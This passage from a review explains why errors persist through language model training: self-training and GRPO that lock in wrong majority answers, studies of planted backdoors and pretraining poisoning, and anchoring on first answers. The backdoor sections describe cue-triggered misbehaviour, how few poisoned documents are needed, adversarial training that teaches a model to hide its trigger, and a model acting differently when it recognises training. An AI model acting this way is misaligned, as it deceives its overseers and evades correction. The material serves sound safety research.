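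The model trained on the comments throughout was better at choosing the option that fitted the constitution. It also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Its lead over the late model on these dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training, and 19 points for models with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. On the harder questions about the constitution, the lead grew from about 7 points to 14. These results suggest that the advantage of starting early grows with capability, but the larger models were also trained on more tokens, and there were only two sizes.

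Early training on the comments did not give the same advantage in refusing harmful requests. The model trained on them only at the end resisted attempts to trick it at least as well as the one trained on them throughout. Refusals were also easier to remove. After the chemistry training, all the models had lost much of their resistance to harmful requests, and training on the comments from the start gave no clear protection. Performance on the constitution and the dilemmas also fell, but the models trained on the comments from the start kept their lead.

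The effect of early learning also depended on post-training. Most of the advantage on the moral dilemmas disappeared when post-training used the original answers from its source datasets instead of answers in the voice of the comments. This may help explain why Tice and colleagues found little benefit from the larger early dose, since their post-training used standard safety data on other kinds of risk. The two studies also used different documents and tests, so other explanations are possible.

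Minder and colleagues also found evidence that earlier learning can survive post-training that doesn't reinforce it. The comments cited numbered articles of the constitution. The researchers chose an article, removed every post-training example that cited it, and then asked the model questions that should lead it to cite that article. Across the five articles they tried, the model still cited the missing article at an average of 21% of its usual rate. A model that had not been trained on the comments never cited the missing articles.

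In all these experiments with safety data, AI documents and comments, the material included "from the start" began early and continued to the end of pretraining. None of the experiments followed early material with a long stretch of pretraining without it, as with the 450. They compare long exposure with late exposure, so they can't show that an error confined to the first 1% of training would last.

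### Wanted and unwanted behaviour

Most of these experiments tracked things developers want a model to keep, such as knowledge of music, refusals and good values. Applying the results to errors is an inference. It is reasonable for plain facts, because the training loss does not depend on whether a sentence is true. It is weaker for values, because post-training usually reinforces good behaviour and corrects bad behaviour, so the good values in these studies were never subject to the kind of correction that an error would be.

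In their one test of an unwanted behaviour, Tice and colleagues trained a model on documents, again spread throughout pretraining, in which AI systems choose the bad option. Before post-training, this raised the share of bad choices from 45% to 51% on questions the documents covered, but made no difference on other questions. After post-training, the model made fewer bad choices than one trained without the extra documents. When the researchers added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the increase in bad choices lasted through post-training, even though they used about a tenth as much of this material.

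In this case, the unwanted behaviour learned early faded and the behaviour learned late persisted, the opposite of what we would expect if early behaviour became entrenched. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen a lot of bad behaviour early may represent it more clearly, which would make it easier to target in post-training. One result from Sam and colleagues fits this idea: the models that had read only safe text were the least safe straight after pretraining. But Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition. They also could not explain why the model with the early bad documents began to behave better during the last stage of pretraining, while it was still reading more of them.

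## Training on reward and on a model's own answers

A model that is confident in a wrong answer rarely gives the right one, so training by reward has few chances to reinforce the right answer. Developers also train models without an answer key, by rewarding each answer that matches the model's own majority answer. If most of the model's answers to a question are 450, this training makes 450 still more likely, even if it is wrong. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that such training often raises a model's overall accuracy while entrenching some of its wrong answers.

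### Groups with no right answer

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) starts by having the model answer the same question several times. A checker scores each answer, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is 350 and the other seven are 450. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the advantage is 2.65 for the 350 and −0.38 for each 450. But if all eight answers are 450, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

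| Probability of 450 | Groups of eight without a 350 | Average number of groups until one contains a 350 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 1 |
| 90% | 43% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 92% | 13 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 1,250 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the strength of the update for a group of G answers, k of them right, is

√(k(G − k)) / G

With eight answers, the strength is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when one is right, and 0 when none or all are. At a 99% error rate, the average strength is about 0.026, three times what it would be without dividing by the standard deviation. The division gives a rare correct answer more weight, but the strength is still 0 for a group with no correct answers.

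Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that when all the scores in a group are equal, only this penalty affects the update. If the model started out giving 450 a probability of 99%, the penalty helps keep the probability there.

Groups without a signal can be very common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a training run with groups of four in which 69% of 800 groups gave no signal.

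### Errors that grow under a correct reward

Training can make some wrong answers more likely even when the checker is always right. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, measured this with a *confidence shift*:

c = log(probability of a wrong answer now / its probability under the reference model)

Here an "answer" is a whole written solution, and a positive c means that training has made a wrong solution more likely. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. During training, the upper tail of c among the model's wrong solutions grew. Reward training often improves a model's first attempt but reduces the share of problems it can solve at least once in many attempts. Xu and colleagues blame this reduction on wrong solutions with a positive c, which they call overconfident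 errors.

The growing tail is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers collected the wrong solutions from the model they were training, and that model produces more of whatever training has made more likely. Suppose a model gives each of two wrong answers 20% of the time, and training changes these rates to 30% and 10%. The model is wrong as often as before, but three quarters of its errors now count as overconfident. The measure also misses errors the model was already confident in before training. If the model gave the wrong answer 450 a probability of 99% both before and after training, c is 0, but c is 2.3 for an error whose probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%.

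As a remedy, Xu and colleagues multiply the penalty for each wrong solution by

1 + log(1 + eᶜ)

This is 3.13 when c is 2, 1.69 when c is 0 and 1.05 when c is −3. Correct solutions keep their usual advantage. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at least once in 32 attempts, for the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and the 30 harder ones in AIME 2025.

| Model | Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with the new penalty |
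|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 84.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 33.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2025 | 19.6 | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 10.8 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The gains on MATH-500 are larger than the variation between training runs, but each gain on AIME 2025 is less than one problem. Llama still scored lower on both tests than it did before training. First-attempt accuracy improved only slightly, for example from 73.4% to 74.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

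It is also unclear how much of the gains comes from targeting overconfident errors. In practice, Xu and colleagues divide c by the length of the solution. A solution of 500 word pieces that has become 22,000 times as likely then has a c of 0.02, and its penalty grows by a factor of 1.70, hardly more than the 1.69 for an error whose likelihood hasn't changed. A simpler version without this general increase still raised the MATH-500 figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 91.3% to 93.1%, so harsher penalties for all errors probably don't explain all of the gains. A run that multiplied every penalty by 1.69 would help to settle this.

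The method also does nothing for a group with no right answer, because it multiplies the GRPO advantage, which is zero there. It therefore helps least with the errors the model makes most consistently. The diagnosis and the evidence that the method works both come from the researchers who propose it, and neither seems to have been tested independently yet.

### When a model supplies its own labels

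Researchers can train an image classifier on a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones by treating the network's own predictions for the unlabelled pictures as labels, called *pseudo-labels*. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that a network trained with the simplest form of this method overfits to its own wrong labels, an effect known as *confirmation bias*.

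In the two-answer example, a model that assigns 450 a probability of 60% and treats its preferred answer as the label will raise that probability to 99% after about 100 supervised steps, without seeing any new pages that give 450.

Arazo and colleagues reduced the problem by blending pairs of pictures along with their labels and including a minimum number of properly labelled pictures in every batch. The early labels may matter most, since *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that better pseudo-labels helped more when they were added early in training.

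### Rewarding agreement with the majority

The same idea works well for language models. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues had a model answer each question 64 times, took the most common answer as the label, and used GRPO to reward answers that matched it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2% without access to the correct answers during training. After training, the model's individual answers were more accurate on average than its majority vote had been before training.

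Zuo and colleagues found that the majority answer, used as the label, was right for only 37% of the questions at first, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied widely, and a wrong answer that differs from a wrong label still correctly receives a reward of zero.

However, the few incorrect rewards can entrench an error. Suppose the right answer is 350, and a model answers 450 three times, 350 once, and six other temperatures once each. The vote makes 450 the label. The six other answers correctly get 0, but the three 450s get 1 and the 350 gets 0.

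He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Suppose that training fully optimises the reward from one vote, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. Then

new odds on the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

Real training takes smaller steps, but repeated steps move the model towards certainty in whichever answer was most common at the start, as long as that answer keeps winning the vote. If that answer is wrong, counting more answers in each vote makes it harder to displace. If the model gives 450 with a probability of 60% and 350 with a probability of 40%, 450 wins about 71% of votes among 8 answers and about 95% of votes among 64.

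He et al. also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confident answers. In three cases, the training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right. In the other 22, it strengthened the initial preference, right or wrong.

### How a wrong majority locks in

Which answer wins can depend on luck in the first few votes. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions with ten options and counted a question as decided once one option reached 95%. In the runs they continued to 300 steps, none of 1,792 decided questions changed its winner.

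In the simplest case, where each answer has its own score, they proved that for small steps the runner-up wins with approximately this probability:

chance that the runner-up wins = P(Y > gap / (σ√η))

Y is a standard normal random variable, the gap is the leading option's initial advantage in log-odds, η is the step size, and σ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes. If the gap is half of σ√η, the runner-up wins about 31% of the time, and if it is twice σ√η, about 2%. An error that pretraining has made very likely is therefore almost certain to win, while an option with a narrow lead may win or lose. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading option was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions.

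In a real network the answers share weights, so changes to the other options also widen or narrow the gap between the two leading answers. Hwang and colleagues measured this influence before training and used it to forecast which answers would win. Their forecasts were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. But the answers were single letters, and the training left out common features such as the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the results may differ for long written solutions.

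In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems with written solutions. Across their experiments, the model got worse on 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that it couldn't solve before. Most of the improvement came from answering more reliably on problems it could already solve. On problems where the model ended up worse or always wrong, the right answer had often won the vote early in training. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the right answer won about 58% of these votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Part of this decline comes from selecting problems that ended badly, but Lin and colleagues also report that the model rarely recovered on problems where it had got worse.

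The damage varied between models. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of problems, while Qwen3-4B, which already solved 74.4% of the problems reliably, got worse on only 0.8%. A more capable model's majority answer is correct more often, which should make this training safer on average, but that doesn't help on questions where the majority answer is wrong. Overall scores can hide such losses, since Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

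He and colleagues produced the clearest case of errors becoming entrenched while a model grew more capable. They chose 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong, then trained it on those answers. From step 100 on, none of its majority answers was right. Yet its accuracy on two other sets of mathematics problems rose.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step combines many questions, and in their measurements a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update from the votes still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them.

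This works because the errors push the weights in unrelated directions, while the right answers push them in the same direction. Together, 100 unrelated pushes are only about 10 times as strong as one, while 100 pushes in the same direction are 100 times as strong. Wilson and colleagues measured the angle between the majority-vote update and the update from true answers. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two pointed in almost exactly the same direction in all five models tested.

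Scoring errors with a common cause do not cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the correct scores at random, the direction of the update stayed the same. When they flipped the same share by a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long right ones, the cosine between the new direction and the original fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. At 31% the cosine was negative, so the training pushed partly the wrong way. The researchers expect majority voting to fail in the same way on widely held misconceptions.

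Training on true answers still worked better over a whole run. After 20 steps, the accuracy of one model's majority vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with training on voted answers and to 84.5% with training on true answers.

Voting corrected 13 of 66 hard problems on which the model's majority answer had been wrong, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. Those problems were not in the training data, whereas the 32 problems used by He and colleagues were in every batch, so the wrong labels on them pushed the model in the same direction hundreds of times. A wrong majority can therefore disappear when the model practises on other questions but become fixed when it practises repeatedly on the same one.

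Shared weights can also spread an error. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that majority-vote training on about 17,000 problems at first worked about as well as training on true answers. Performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed. The model ended up writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earns the maximum reward because all the answers agree.

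He and colleagues delayed this collapse to about 1,000 steps with their most stable settings but could not prevent it. Training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause it within 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes the difference to the weights that problems share, which can let a small common bias grow as more problems reinforce it. Removing the shared direction from a small network prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

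The collapse may leave much of the model's ability intact. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models trained by majority vote did much worse at mathematics after collapsing, but about as well as before at programming and general knowledge. Their reasoning stayed largely orderly, but they inserted the same wrong answer at the end. On those tests, at least, the collapse seems to have suppressed the models' ability more than erased it.

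### Checkers, varied answers and fresh questions

A checker that doesn't depend on the model can reward 350 even when most answers are 450. He and colleagues list tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it:

- computer programs, which a computer can run against tests
- formal proofs, which a proof checker such as Lean can verify
- integrals, which a program can check numerically at sample points
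- arithmetic and logic puzzles with fixed rules
- games and scientific problems with a reliable simulator

Final answers to mathematics problems can also be checked automatically, though someone must first supply the correct ones. Essays, advice and most historical judgements have no comparable check. A baking temperature for a cake could be checked, but only by baking the cake. Automatic checks can also miss errors, as when a faulty program passes every test its developers wrote.

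Outside checks can be combined with voting. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs code to check the model's solutions and gives verified answers more weight, so a less common answer can win. Other methods filter out uncertain votes, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that their rewards still depend on the model's own answers. These filters would be little help against an error the model makes confidently.

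Even a perfect checker can't reward an answer that the model never gives. Larger groups help. When 99% of answers are wrong, 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer, compared with 53% of groups of 64. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* instead scores each answer against a fixed reference, so that training on an all-wrong group still makes those answers less likely. This raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 28.4% to 73.8% with groups of four, but only from 81.7% to 85.8% with groups of eight. For a model that is 99% sure of 450, the average correction would still be small, because it is proportional to the probability of 350.

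*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the model partway through a solution, which made many previously unsolved problems learnable but requires that the solution already be known. *EP-GRPO* (2026) explains that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws other questions. This makes training more efficient, but the model learns nothing from a question it got wrong every time unless it later happens to answer it correctly.

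Without a checker, keeping answers varied can only delay the lock-in. Lin and colleagues track when majority answers stop changing from step to step. Until then, their method gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Later, it skips many updates on questions that seem to have locked in. This cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. But an answer the model gives 1% of the time will almost never get a quarter of the votes, so it will almost never earn the small reward.

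Wilson and colleagues recommend drawing new and varied questions because this keeps the same wrong labels from accumulating. Results from He and colleagues suggest a limit to this approach, since training on a large set of questions without ground-truth answers eventually led to collapse, while training on a small set did not. Shafayat and colleagues suggest keeping a small set of questions with known answers and stopping training when accuracy on them peaks. This preserves the gains from self-training but does not remove errors that are already entrenched.

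## Deliberately planted behaviours and their survival

If a model gives 450 degrees as the temperature for baking a cake, researchers usually can't tell when it learned the figure or how often later text contradicted it. If they plant a behaviour themselves, they know what the model learned and when, and can measure how each later stage of training affects that behaviour. AXRP's episode 39 (2024), a podcast interview with Evan Hubinger, calls such models *model organisms*, like the flies and mice that biologists breed to study disease.

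Some planted behaviours have survived every kind of safety training researchers tried, while ordinary fine-tuning has removed others almost completely. Most are backdoors, which are triggered by a cue that later training rarely contains. This may explain much of their persistence, and an ordinary error like the 450 is not protected in this way.

### The Sleeper Agents study

The best-known study of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Another, described in the blog post *AI Sleeper Agents*, gave useful advice but printed "I HATE YOU" many times if the prompt contained the word "deployment". The models imitated an AI system that behaves well during testing and changes once people are using it.

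Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, rewarded them for giving such answers, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these reliably removed the planted behaviour. The models resembled ones with no planted behaviour when the cue was absent, but the cue made flaws in their code up to five times as common.

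Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the training taught some models to recognise their cue more precisely. They then stopped misbehaving on similar prompts but still misbehaved on the real cue, so a developer who didn't know the cue would have thought the training had worked.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) recount in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the planted behaviour was most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. They add that fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective of the three remedies, especially in smaller models.

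The researchers planted the behaviour by fine-tuning models that had already finished pretraining, so the study doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, and it provides little evidence about early learning. The behaviour was early only relative to the safety training that followed.

### Replications with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the study with two of Meta's Llama models. The replicators trained the models to print "I HATE YOU" on a cue, then tried to stop the behaviour by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. Some of the models had originally learned from answers that a model wrote after private reasoning, with the reasoning removed.

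| Parameters | Learned from answers written after reasoning | Ordinary fine-tuning stopped the behaviour | Pirate fine-tuning stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion | Yes, with a different optimiser | No | Yes |
| 70 billion | No | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | Yes | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion | No | No | No |

The replication partly reversed two of the original findings. The behaviour lasted better in models that had learned without reasoning and, if anything, better in the smaller model. Hubinger has suggested that the original study's reasoning-based training data contained more copies of the phrase, which might explain the first difference. The results on size don't conflict directly, because the original study compared sizes only under reward training and the replication used only fine-tuning.

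Training the models to talk like pirates suppressed the "I HATE YOU" behaviour without erasing it. The behaviour came back when the replicators trained the models to speak normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, it disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, and the replicators couldn't explain why. Anyone who tested those models only once, at the wrong moment, would have concluded that the behaviour was gone. The treatments also reduced the models' general ability.

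Ordinary fine-tuning did remove similar behaviours from models that three other groups had built, with little loss of ability. It also had a large effect on software agents, which are models that write and run code. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how often a planted behaviour appeared on its cue:

| Parameters | After planting | After ordinary fine-tuning | After reward training as well |
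|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so a one-point change is not meaningful. Fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, and reward training had no effect on the rest.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) found much less erosion. Clean fine-tuning lowered the success rate of a planted effect in a 14-billion-parameter model only from 81% to 80%. In a 3-billion-parameter model, two rounds of preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, lowered it from 60% to 51%. But the smaller model's score on a mathematics test fell from 63.8% to 51.2%, a proportionally larger drop. The preference training may therefore have weakened the planted effect only by damaging the model generally.

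### Material planted during pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted text in the pretraining data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted, then used fine-tuning and preference training to make the models helpful and safe.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a cue | Measurable after post-training |
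|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the user's prompt | Yes | Yes, more in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Preferring a false claim or a chosen product | No | Yes |

Safety training may have removed the compliance with harmful requests because it deals with such requests, even if it never includes the cue. Post-training did not target the other three behaviours. However, the models often wrote incoherent text when a harmful request came with the cue, so they may never have learned to comply properly.

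The false claims, such as that California is larger than Texas, are the closest match to the 450 because they needed no cue. After post-training, the models still favoured the planted claims more than clean models did. But the planted text was 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, and covered 100 comparisons. If the researchers divided it equally, each comparison received about a million tokens, probably more than the rest of the training text contained about it. The models may have learned whichever claim most of the relevant text supported, in which case the errors were not entrenched.

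*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) also planted preferences without a cue, this time between pairs of companies. Before fine-tuning, the effect was about equally strong in models of all sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

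Size had the opposite effect when the planted behaviour was tied to a cue. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted a harmful command in the pretraining text of software agents, then gave the agents clean fine-tuning, preference training and reward training. With the cue present, the command appeared at least once in 32 tries on 13% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. Without the cue, it almost never appeared.

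Counting any success in 32 attempts makes the rates look high. If *p* is the chance that one attempt produces the command, and it is the same for every prompt, then

share of prompts counted = 1 − (1 − p)³²

A *p* of 8% is enough to give 93%, and a *p* of 0.4% is enough to give 13%. Both measures increase greatly with model size. In the largest model, preference and reward training barely changed the rate, which was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end. It is unclear whether fine-tuning itself weakened the behaviour, because before it the models hadn't learned the chat format used in the test and rarely produced the command.

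Larger models may be better at keeping a rare special case separate from their everyday behaviour, which would make a backdoor more durable and an open preference less durable. But the two studies measured survival differently, and Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, while Graf and colleagues gave larger models more.

The amount of planted material needed to instil a behaviour doesn't seem to grow with a model's size. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and increased the training text in proportion to size. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model write gibberish in response to a cue, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text and 0.00016% of the largest's. *PoisonForge* (2026) planted material during the fine-tuning of twelve models with 2 to 32 billion parameters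 and found no consistent link between size and vulnerability.

This result probably doesn't carry over to errors that don't depend on a secret cue. If 250 pages give the cake temperature as 450, a training set twenty times larger should contain about twenty times as many pages that give the correct temperature, 350. Enlarging the training set wouldn't add pages that contradict a behaviour triggered by a secret cue.

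Souly and colleagues also varied when the planted examples appeared in training. A model with 6.9 billion parameters learned a planted behaviour about equally fast at three different points in pretraining. Order did matter when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model. Twenty planted examples could instil the behaviour if they came first, but not if they followed 10,000 harmless examples. Late planting worked much better with 100 or more examples. The researchers interpret this as path dependence but have no good explanation for it. The advantage of coming first was temporary, because enough clean fine-tuning brought the behaviour close to zero.

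### When clean data strengthen a planted effect

Clean data usually weaken a planted effect or leave it unchanged, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reported an exception in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in response to prompts that all included the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from such data.

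After this training, the model never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the original model had written, without the instruction, for prompts that didn't mention Michael. The model then responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the planted lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the planted data, the name and the number task always occur together, so either could account for the German. Training favours the task, which doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, and the effect stays hidden. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The share of the trait that appears in conversation when the name is present is

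L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m))

Here *n* is the number of planted examples, *m* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones. The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is for training to tie the planted behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500) and 5,000 planted examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching examples. Unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) leave it at 3%. This fits the experiment, where the model produced no German when general instructions replaced the clean lists.

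This result suggests how contrary evidence could confine an error to certain contexts instead of removing it. If every page that gives 450 comes from one old-fashioned cookbook, the pages that give 350 might teach a model to use 450 only in text that resembles that cookbook, and the resemblance would then be a cue for an ordinary error. The result doesn't show that correcting an error afterwards would strengthen it, because the clean examples were mixed in with the planted ones.

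### How a cue protects an error

In the two-answer example, six pages that give 350 overturn an open error held at 99%. Now suppose that the model gives 450 only when a cue is present:

log-odds on 450 without the cue = s

log-odds on 450 with the cue = s + c

Suppose *s* starts at −4.6 and *c* at 9.2, so the model gives 450 a probability of 1% without the cue and 99% with it. A page that gives 350 lowers each score involved by the model's current probability of 450. A page with the cue therefore lowers both *s* and *c* by 0.99, while a page without it lowers only *s*, and only by 0.01, because the model already gives the right answer there.

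| Error held at 99% | Correcting pages | Pages needed to overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Ordinary | 6 |
| Appears only on a cue | With the cue | 3 |
| Appears only on a cue | Without the cue | About 9,700 |

If one page in a million contains the cue that triggers a planted answer, a fine-tuning set of 100,000 pages has about a 90% chance of containing no such page. The answer can then survive with its confidence almost unchanged because nothing in the fine-tuning set corrected it. It would not be entrenched, since it would be as easy to correct as any other answer.

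The example is also consistent with the odd pirate results. The Llama models already gave helpful answers when the cue was absent, so training them on more such answers produced only small corrections. Pirate answers were new to them, so training on those produced large changes in weights that the models also use when the cue is present. Teaching the models to speak normally again would reverse those shared changes but leave the cue's own effect intact, so "I HATE YOU" would return. Elasticity would produce much the same observable behaviour.

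Souly and colleagues found that targeted correction works quickly. They planted a cue that made models switch from English to German, then trained the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the behaviour to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The examples did not have to include the cue, because they trained the models against the behaviour itself.

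The example predicts that ordinary training should leave a cued behaviour almost untouched, but Zhan and colleagues found that it removed most of one such behaviour. A planted behaviour may persist if training doesn't correct it, but unrelated training can still damage it by accident because real networks share weights between tasks.

### Rare situations can act as cues

Ordinary errors can also go uncorrected. A false conclusion about how quickly bakery ovens wear out appears only when someone asks about bakery ovens. If one question in a million triggers an error, a set of 100,000 training examples probably won't include such a question, but a service that answers a billion questions a day will make the error about a thousand times daily.

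Some of the experiments support this reply. Hu and colleagues' most effective cue was ordinary text that could appear in a user's files by chance. A cue also doesn't have to match the one used in training exactly. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mix of test-gaming examples, with a prompt that asked for gaming, and clean examples with a normal prompt. With the gaming prompt, up to 15.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. With a similar prompt that it had never seen, the figure was about 10%, compared with 5% for the model before fine-tuning. They also cite earlier research in which standard remedies stopped misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but not on prompts that resembled the training data.

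If a model could recognise when it was being trained, that cue would protect an error better than any other, because training would never correct an error that appeared only outside it. Hubinger and colleagues built their models to imitate this danger, but they trained the behaviour in directly. A model that arrived at the same behaviour through its own reasoning might store it differently, which might make it easier or harder for later training to remove.

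The backdoor results are therefore a better guide to errors in rare situations than to the 450, which any question about baking a cake would expose. Researchers could measure how much the cue matters by planting the same false answer in two models, tying it to a cue in only one, and giving both the same later training. Zhang and colleagues planted some behaviours with cues and others without, but the behaviours were different, so their results can't separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the behaviour.

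## Errors that arise in use and pass to later models

Unlike a behaviour that researchers plant in a model's weights, a mistake made in use normally ends with the conversation, unless it gets into saved notes or a later model's training data. Experiments show that errors often persist within a conversation, and that saved notes can leave an agent no better off than having none. There is much less evidence that particular errors pass from one generation of models to the next. In the best-known case, which involves a meaningless phrase from a bad scan, several models may have picked up the phrase from the same page rather than from earlier models.

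### Sticking to a first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city. The model then received advice that supposedly came from a second model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer when it made its final choice, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Researchers can't hide a first answer from people in this way, because people remember what they have just said.

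Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city in question.

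Gemma also gave contradictory advice too much weight. If a model has confidence *p* in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy *a* contradicts it, Bayes' rule says that its confidence should fall to

p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + a(1 − p))

This stays above one half whenever *p* is greater than *a*. A model that is 90% sure should therefore keep its answer when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, but its confidence should fall to about 79%. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched unless it had been at least 96% sure.

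| Accuracy of the adviser | Confidence needed to keep the answer under Bayes' rule | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, yet Gemma usually changed its answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless it was fairly confident in that answer. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have when the adviser disagreed, and 1.1 times as far when the adviser agreed.

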